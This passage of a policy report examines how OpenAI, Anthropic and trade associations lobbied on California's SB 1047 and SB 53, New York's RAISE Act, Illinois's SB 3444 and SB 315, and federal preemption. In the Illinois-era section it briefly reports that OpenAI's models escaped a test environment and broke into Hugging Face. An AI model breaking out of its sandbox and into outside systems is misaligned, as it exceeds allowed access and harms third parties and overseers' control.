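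OpenAI proposed no changes to the bill in its letter. It thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, so it may have asked for changes in private. It also has a reasonable excuse for proposing none, because no amendment can turn a state bill into a federal one.

Anthropic proposed many changes, some of which made the bill considerably weaker. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of them. The requests for a longer reporting deadline and narrower whistleblower protections would have reduced Anthropic's own obligations. The central change, letting companies decide the content of their protocols, had a better justification. Anthropic said that applying its own policy to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities, so a state agency could easily demand the wrong precautions. Its alternative relied on companies fearing liability after a catastrophe, which is a weak deterrent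 if the damage would exceed everything the company owns. But Anthropic did keep the testing framework, the publication duty and some legal consequence for failure, all of which it said it supported.

The question about another bill is the most important one for OpenAI, because its whole case rested on federal law. It named three bills without comparable duties, when it could have named a federal bill with mandatory testing or said that it would support one. It could also have supported SB 1047 without giving up on a federal law, because the bill would not apply where federal law preempted it. OpenAI could still reasonably worry about conflicting state laws in the meantime. But the charge of inconsistency is largely fair, because OpenAI opposed the one bill close to passing that contained testing duties like those it had endorsed, and offered no equivalent. Saunders and Kokotajlo also said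 that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, but the letter alone is not enough to show that.

### Was Anthropic's final letter an endorsement?

Whether Anthropic supported the amended bill is harder to settle. Legislators had removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and a rule on uniform pricing, and had made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks and the Attorney General's power to seek a court order before any harm. Anthropic had promised support only if legislators made every change it requested, so it broke no promise by withholding a full endorsement.

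The Decoder read the letter as cautious support. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, went further and said that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". Others consider the letter neutral. They argue that "likely outweigh" is not a request to sign, because a governor who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing can sensibly veto it and wait for a better one.

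The wording of Anthropic's 2024 letter favors reading it as neutral. Anthropic said it wanted to help inform Newsom's decision, listed pros and cons, and never asked him to sign. By contrast, Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025 that it was "endorsing SB 53", Wiener's later and narrower bill. The 2024 letter still helped SB 1047, because a company that the bill would bind told the governor that the burden was feasible. Anthropic's final position met the demand not to oppose the bill, but not the demand to actively support it.

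### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Companies had made a similar case in Brussels for regulating uses. The concern about smaller models is a weak argument for leaving the largest ones uncovered, since a legislature could extend the bill to cover both.

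Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act. CalChamber had raised the objection to computing thresholds in its letter three weeks earlier, but others had raised it too, and the message does not show whose lobbying, if anyone's, persuaded Newsom.

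## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: letters, silence and trade associations

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend rules for the most capable models. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. That month New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Both bills would make companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Hardly any frontier developer opposed either bill in its own name, and most of the open opposition came from trade associations.

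### What the two laws require

SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers.

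California does not prescribe what a framework must contain, so it mainly holds a company to its own promises. A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard that can be. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards described in its framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and that this model had shown none. But OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

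Legislators weakened SB 53 late in the session. According to *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the amended bill, the amendments dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it leads to death or injury. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths, the figure in an earlier committee analysis, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final text.

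Outsiders cannot tell who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press, a news outlet, that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the outlet asked for names, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but no direct correspondence with Wiener.

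New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act after passing it. The state's governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, then sign it in return for changes that legislators promise to pass later. These changes are called chapter amendments, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

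The sponsors won back some of their text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required companies to describe their safety measures in more detail, and secured a new state office with broader authority than California's. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The table draws mainly on a comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

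| | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
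| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | Replaced by the amended text | January 1, 2027 |

The amended RAISE Act has no audit requirement and no whistleblower section of its own. Cooley attributes both cuts to the 2026 amendments, while MultiState says legislators had made them in an earlier round. The 72-hour deadline is also weaker than it seems, because the amendments copied California's narrower definition of an incident, including its treatment of stolen weights (San Francisco Public Press, 2026). Gounardes had written the original bill so that companies would have to report such a theft before anyone was hurt.

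### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the last major amendments. Like OpenAI in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic said it preferred federal rules. But it concluded that California should act anyway, because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs and disclosures.

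Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 meets even the demand for active support. Anthropic is the only frontier developer in the committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents. It gave up fairly little by supporting the bill, though, because SB 53 met its 2024 requests on company-written protocols, reporting deadlines and customer checks. Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and other developers already did.

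Anthropic also wanted provisions that the bill lacked, such as requiring more detail about companies' tests and letting regulators update the rules. Legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. The San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic had spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53. That figure doesn't show what Anthropic asked for, so the company could have helped weaken the bill before endorsing it, or could equally well have argued against the cuts.

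### OpenAI's "harmonization" letter and its two readings

On August 11, 2025, while legislators were still negotiating SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) recommended "harmonizing state-based AI regulation with emerging global standards". Without mentioning SB 53, he asked California to treat developers as "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or enter into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency.

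OpenAI could already meet both conditions, because it had announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models' national security-related capabilities. The proposal therefore resembled OpenAI's 2022 amendment to the EU AI Act, which would have exempted OpenAI's own systems.

One tracker of AI companies' policy advocacy recorded OpenAI as opposing SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute recorded "No public stance" and listed the letter under preemption.

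OpenAI could be said to have taken "no public stance" on SB 53 because it never asked Newsom to veto the bill or legislators to reject it. The committee did not list it as an opponent, and Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. OpenAI has also shown that it can take a clear position on a bill. The subject line of its letter on children's use of chatbots, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), gives the bill's number and the word "SUPPORT".

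The argument that OpenAI opposed SB 53 depends on what its proposal would have done. Lehane wrote that the EU Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", which were then proposed in SB 53. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety. If California had accepted the proposal, OpenAI would have counted as compliant with SB 53 without doing anything the bill required. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, made this objection.

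OpenAI has a reasonable defense on the EU Code, because a company that follows it already has to manage severe risks, and writing similar reports for two governments wastes effort. But Lehane asked California to accept a signature to the Code without checking whether the developer followed it. The federal route was weaker still, since a company could agree to let an agency test for national security risks without having to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers. SB 53 as passed addresses duplication more narrowly, and lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict.

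"Oppose unless amended" would describe OpenAI's letter better than either tracker's label, though OpenAI never registered that position. "No public stance" is accurate about its formal position but misleading about what it wanted. "Preemption" is not quite right either, because OpenAI was asking a state to stand aside voluntarily. The letter fails the demand for non-opposition, because OpenAI tried to escape duties close to its own voluntary commitments and offered a much weaker substitute.

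Meta also avoided taking a position on SB 53 until the Legislature had passed it. Meta then called the bill a step in the right direction, with some areas for improvement.

### The subpoenas

In August 2025, the month of Lehane's letter, a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company. But the subpoena also requested all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to the news story *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Calvin made this public in October, after Newsom had signed the bill, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

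OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and refused to hand over any documents. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation justifies questions about Encode's funding. It is a less convincing reason to demand everything Encode had written about the bill, although those messages could in principle have shown coordination with Musk. The request alone can't prove that OpenAI meant to influence the bill, but it put pressure on a sponsor with three full-time employees while legislators were negotiating, and it would not appear in any lobbying register.

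### OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53

A year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. The month before, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

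Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller developers would struggle to pay. He added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument about costs in 2025, saying that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often cannot. If legislators applied the rules only above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, most small developers would avoid those costs. OpenAI also said that its new safeguards had delayed its research at great cost, so it has a commercial reason to want its large rivals to bear the same cost, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

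### How associations fought the RAISE Act

The trade associations Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Chamber of Progress and NetChoice signed a joint letter opposing the RAISE Act in May 2025, before legislators voted on it. The letter appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

In June, the AI Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source AI, warned legislators of a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It repeated Meta's complaint about SB 1047, that such duties are unrealistic for developers of open models. The complaint has some merit, but "ban" is an overstatement because the New York bill prohibited only releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

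A week later, CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto the bill, saying it would expose developers to lawsuits for harm they did not cause or intend. That was also exaggerated, because according to MultiState, only the attorney general could enforce the law, and private parties could not sue under it. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, said the bill "misses the mark" and would burden startups.

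Individual developers said much less. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond to a reporter's questions about the bill, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticized the bill. He found some of its key definitions too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Gounardes replied that he had designed the bill to exclude small companies. He was mostly right, since the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Clark's worry makes more sense for a company that has raised a lot of money but earns little, because a $10 million fine could hurt it badly.

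Some companies that were silent in public still lobbied. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Bores had sent drafts to the leading AI companies before he introduced the bill. He told Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that some groups had engaged substantively, and he most harshly criticized Californian venture capital groups that had offered no real edits and then spent money to kill the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Leading the Future also ran ads against Bores, who was by then running for Congress.

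By December, much of the industry was asking Hochul to copy SB 53. Lobbyists argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Uniform rules save money, but California could also have achieved uniformity by raising its standards to New York's. CCIA had opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California's law as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

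Hochul explained the changes in her signing memo, where she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Clark and the AI Alliance had also called the bill unclear. Hochul may have reached the same view independently, but Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

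### Who is responsible for an association's letter?

Google and Meta belong to Tech:NYC as well as CCIA, according to the National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025). Membership does not establish what either company wanted, since a member may have proposed a letter, accepted it without much thought, or argued against it and lost. The AI Alliance's letter names no members. Field's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025) reports that the group, whose backers include universities as well as companies, spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on ads against the RAISE Act. A university that joined to work on open-source research may never have chosen to campaign against a safety bill.

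The Future of Life Institute handles this problem inconsistently. It says Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", but for Google it says only that a group with ties to the company opposed the act. It lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google alone. TechNet's members also include OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the same week that TechNet opposed it, so membership alone is not enough to hold a company responsible for a trade association's position.

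This and OpenAI's case both support a reply that any member company can give, which is that an association doesn't necessarily speak for all its members on every bill. In their joint letter on SB 53, TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber complained that the bill left out smaller developers whose models might be dangerous. Lehane had asked California to exempt smaller developers a month earlier, so TechNet almost certainly wasn't speaking for OpenAI on that point.

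The reply is weaker for a company that never says where it disagrees. Anthropic, a TechNet member, publicly supported SB 53 while TechNet opposed it, so members can dissent without leaving the association. Google and Meta could have said in one sentence that they did not share CCIA's request for a veto. Investors in the climate sector ask for much the same thing when they request that companies review their association memberships. A fair assessment would count an association's letter as weak evidence against a silent member, and as stronger evidence if the member helped write it or paid a large share of the association's budget. There is no public record of who wrote the letters against the RAISE Act or how much each member paid the associations.

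## Illinois in 2026: OpenAI's change of position on liability and audits

After California and New York, Illinois was the next large state to consider frontier AI legislation. In February 2026 two Democratic state senators filed rival bills a day apart. Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261 would have required safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, while Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. OpenAI testified for Cunningham's bill in April. About five weeks later it disowned the bill's central clause and endorsed a bill that grew out of Edly-Allen's.

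### How the liability shield would have worked

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing power.

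A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. So if a hacker directed a model step by step in an attack that caused $1 billion in damage, the developer could still have been sued.

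Without such a law, victims can sue for negligence, where they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. They can also sue under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective design, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled how far product liability law applies to AI models, and a third bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, proposed rules for this. For a few very dangerous activities, such as blasting, courts impose liability regardless of fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, had that kind of rule in mind when she said that SB 3444 set the bar "very low" (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

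Suppose terrorists use a model to make a pathogen that kills 500 people, and the developer had skipped a cheap test that most of its competitors run. In a negligence case, the victims' families could argue that a careful developer would have run the test. They might still lose, because a court could decide that the terrorists' crime, rather than the missing test, caused the deaths. Under SB 3444, if the developer's own protocol didn't include the test, the families would have had to prove recklessness, roughly that the developer knew of a serious danger and ignored it. The bill protected developers only when there were at least 100 casualties, so the families would have had a better case if the pathogen had killed 50 people.

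A shield of this kind can be defensible only if it requires demanding precautions. A legislature may want to reward such precautions, and a developer may publish more about its tests if it doesn't expect plaintiffs to use the results against it. The precautions in this bill were not demanding, because the protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on stricter liability bills in other states, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" in exchange for very little.

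OpenAI would have had to do almost nothing new to qualify for protection. A developer with a suitable protocol also qualified if it agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice or let a federal agency evaluate its models. Lehane had proposed both routes to California, and OpenAI had already committed to both. SB 3444 also accepted compliance with another state's similar law, so OpenAI could have gained protection in Illinois by complying with California's SB 53, which already required it to publish and follow a safety framework.

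### The April hearing and the reaction

A Senate subcommittee heard testimony on both bills on April 9. Cutinello (2026) described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI" in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes that description to Cunningham. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill, warning of inconsistent state requirements and calling for a federal framework. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired "we support approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

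Anthropic publicly opposed the bill the following week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated by saying "all", since the shield did not cover intentional or reckless conduct. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would also have made large chatbot providers publish child protection plans and report incidents involving children. Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to favor this part. ChatGPT has far more consumer users than Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, so the duties would probably have cost OpenAI more.

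Transformer reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Some OpenAI employees were disappointed that the company supported the bill, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

### SB 315 and its audits

Legislators then negotiated privately with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. On May 13, Senate Democrats announced eight AI bills, including Edly-Allen's SB 315. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, backed SB 315 the same day, and an Anthropic lobbyist told a Senate committee that Anthropic also supported it, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026).

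| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Only as a condition of the shield | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Outside audits | No | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Child protection plan for chatbots | No | Yes | No |
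| Liability for catastrophes | Removed unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | No shield | No shield and no new liability |
| Supported by | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |

The audit requirement goes beyond the laws in California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

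An auditor could therefore catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but could not order the company to adopt a better test. Audits would still be useful in cases like the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where an independent auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

The audits were already in SB 3261 on February 3, according to the official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), so OpenAI did not propose them but accepted a duty that the sponsor had wanted from the start. But the final bill omitted the child protection plan. Edly-Allen told Moore that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations. Those red lines could have been OpenAI's, which would make its endorsement part of a trade. Or the senators may have split the subject between bills, since others in the package dealt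 with chatbots. A stricter House bill, which Anthropic also supported, kept the child protections.

Trade associations opposed the audits even after OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed them. TechNet, to which both companies belong, told a committee on May 20 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). That was a fair concern, and amendments that week clarified who could perform an audit and what it should cover. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but startups that small would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. Kudon had a better point about the bill's definitions. A small company that adapts a very large model may count as a frontier developer, which would require it to provide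 a short transparency report and report incidents, but not to have an audit.

The amendments also postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert writes that those who had asked for changes included Senate Republicans, a state agency, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, but does not say who asked for which. The liability clause is much weaker than SB 3444's shield because it leaves existing grounds for a lawsuit in place and only avoids adding new ones.

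The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21. The House passed it unanimously six days later, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*.

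### Was OpenAI "silent" on the shield?

In written testimony that Transformer published in part on May 15, Niedermeyer told the Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped coordinate state rules with emerging national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

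Part of this is credible. SB 3444 did contain the two compliance routes that OpenAI wanted from states, and in Tolomia's account of the April testimony, Niedermeyer argued about inconsistent state rules, not liability.

But the liability shield was central to SB 3444, and a supporter could not have overlooked it. The bill did not require developers to publish a safety protocol. It only exempted them from liability if they published one and met the other conditions, so without the shield it would have required almost nothing. If OpenAI did not support the shield, it could have said so in April, when journalists asked about a bill they described as a liability shield. Its spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this". On June 1, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly, and by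 that standard it supported the shield in April.

It is less clear whether OpenAI wrote the liability shield. The word "initiative" suggests that OpenAI brought the bill to Cunningham, and the two compliance routes look like OpenAI's work. But a sponsor can add to a company's draft, and only the drafts could show who added the shield.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

SB 3444 was not advancing. Experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass. The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows no vote on it, and by mid-May Cunningham was promoting the package that contained SB 315. OpenAI therefore gave up little by disowning the shield. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, but probably because of a routine deadline, as one of Edly-Allen's own bills went back the same day.

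Bad publicity probably contributed to the change too. Niedermeyer's testimony responds to how people had read OpenAI's position, which is the most direct evidence for any of the possible causes. Anthropic's opposition made the position harder to defend, because Anthropic was publicly rejecting a liability shield that would have protected it. Still, OpenAI defended its approach after the first critical reports, so neither pressure worked immediately.

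The evidence about staff pressure is weaker. An employee told Transformer that staff raised the political donations of OpenAI's president at a tense meeting with Lehane in May. The employee also said that staff had complained to Lehane's team about some of the company's own policy actions. Transformer places the meeting shortly before OpenAI's statement of June 1, so it may have taken place after the company endorsed SB 315. Earlier complaints could have influenced the decision, but there is no public account of how OpenAI made it.

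None of this fully explains why OpenAI accepted audits. It could have dropped SB 3444 and said nothing about SB 315, or backed SB 315 on condition that legislators removed the audit requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, had expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he said Illinois looked like a "deliberate reset" after a period when OpenAI's lobbying had been "extremely reactive and haphazard". His surprise deserves some weight because he has good reason to distrust OpenAI.

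Lehane told Politico that, with Congress deadlocked, he wanted large states to pass matching laws that would amount to a national standard. That explains why OpenAI wanted a bill in Illinois, but the audits made the Illinois law less like the other two, as Kudon complained. OpenAI may have decided to accept audits to get a law it otherwise found acceptable, especially since they would start in 2028 and check the company against a framework it writes itself. It may also have become more worried about the risks. In either case, its position had changed considerably since it opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits.

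## Federal law: overriding state rules, calls for a slowdown, and the charge of regulatory capture

Companies that opposed state AI bills usually said they wanted a federal law instead, but Congress still has not passed one. The proposal that came closest to passing in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI but would not have replaced their laws with any federal safety rule.

### Attempts to override state laws

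In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not repeal them. In April 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* reported that preemption efforts had "repeatedly failed" and that the White House's latest proposal to Congress faced "an uphill climb".

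OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption in March 2025, in their comments on the White House's AI plan. OpenAI suggested that companies could cooperate voluntarily with federal testers in return. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times. In a December 2026 post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had put substantial resources into fighting several preemption attempts, mostly in private. Outsiders cannot check the private work, but his account fits what the company did in public.

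The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, listed as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), was the first serious attempt to combine preemption with federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which would have overridden state laws on frontier AI but required outside evaluators to assess the developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

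Trahan has since revised the bill. Neither the new version nor the two rival proposals from December would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so a bill that only blocks state laws now has little chance of passing.

The White House's position is less clear. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Yet Hashim and colleagues say the administration now, in effect, approves advanced models before release. A White House body has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external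 safety auditors.

### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say. Federal agencies also have advantages that a state attorney general lacks, such as classified intelligence about biological weapons and staff who already test models for national security risks. And if California alone blocked a dangerous model, people in Nevada could still use it, so the power to stop a release makes most sense at the national level.

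The companies more often complain about a "patchwork" of state rules, but that complaint is weaker so far. California, New York and Illinois set different deadlines for reporting incidents, for example, but a company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest. The complaint would be stronger if ten states each required an audit under a different standard, or if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's.

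These arguments support a federal law, but not all of them support overriding the states. Congress can set a floor, which every developer must meet and any state may exceed, or a ceiling, which no state may exceed. A floor would bring in federal expertise and national blocking powers. Only a ceiling gives companies completely uniform rules, but it also prevents states from fixing mistakes in the federal law.

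If Congress overrides state rules without passing an adequate federal law, no rule is left at all. The 2025 moratorium would have had that effect for most of its ten years unless Congress had acted separately. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all have fallen within that period. Passing preemption first would also have given the companies less reason to support a federal law later, because they would already have what they wanted from it.

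### Did the company offer a federal rule at least as strong?

One way to judge a company that asks for preemption is to check whether it has proposed federal text at least as strong as the state law it opposes or wants to override. SB 53 already applies a small version of this test to federal incident-reporting rules. The comparison has to cover each duty separately, as well as the power to change the rules later, because preemption can take that power from a state even if the federal duties initially match its own.

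OpenAI failed this test in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047 and named three federal bills without comparable duties. Its 2025 request for preemption also failed, because voluntary cooperation with federal testers is weaker than a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework. By June 2026 OpenAI had a more substantial federal proposal, with evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined what carrying out the proposal would require and concluded that it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". A company's alternative hardly matches a state law already in force if it must wait for steps that nobody has taken.

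OpenAI's other idea in 2026 was "reverse federalism", in which large states would pass similar laws first and Congress could then adopt what they had in common. Lehane gave the first half of this plan, matching state laws, as the reason for working on a bill in Illinois. He similarly told Axios that OpenAI was promoting its economic proposals in the states because they had a better chance there.

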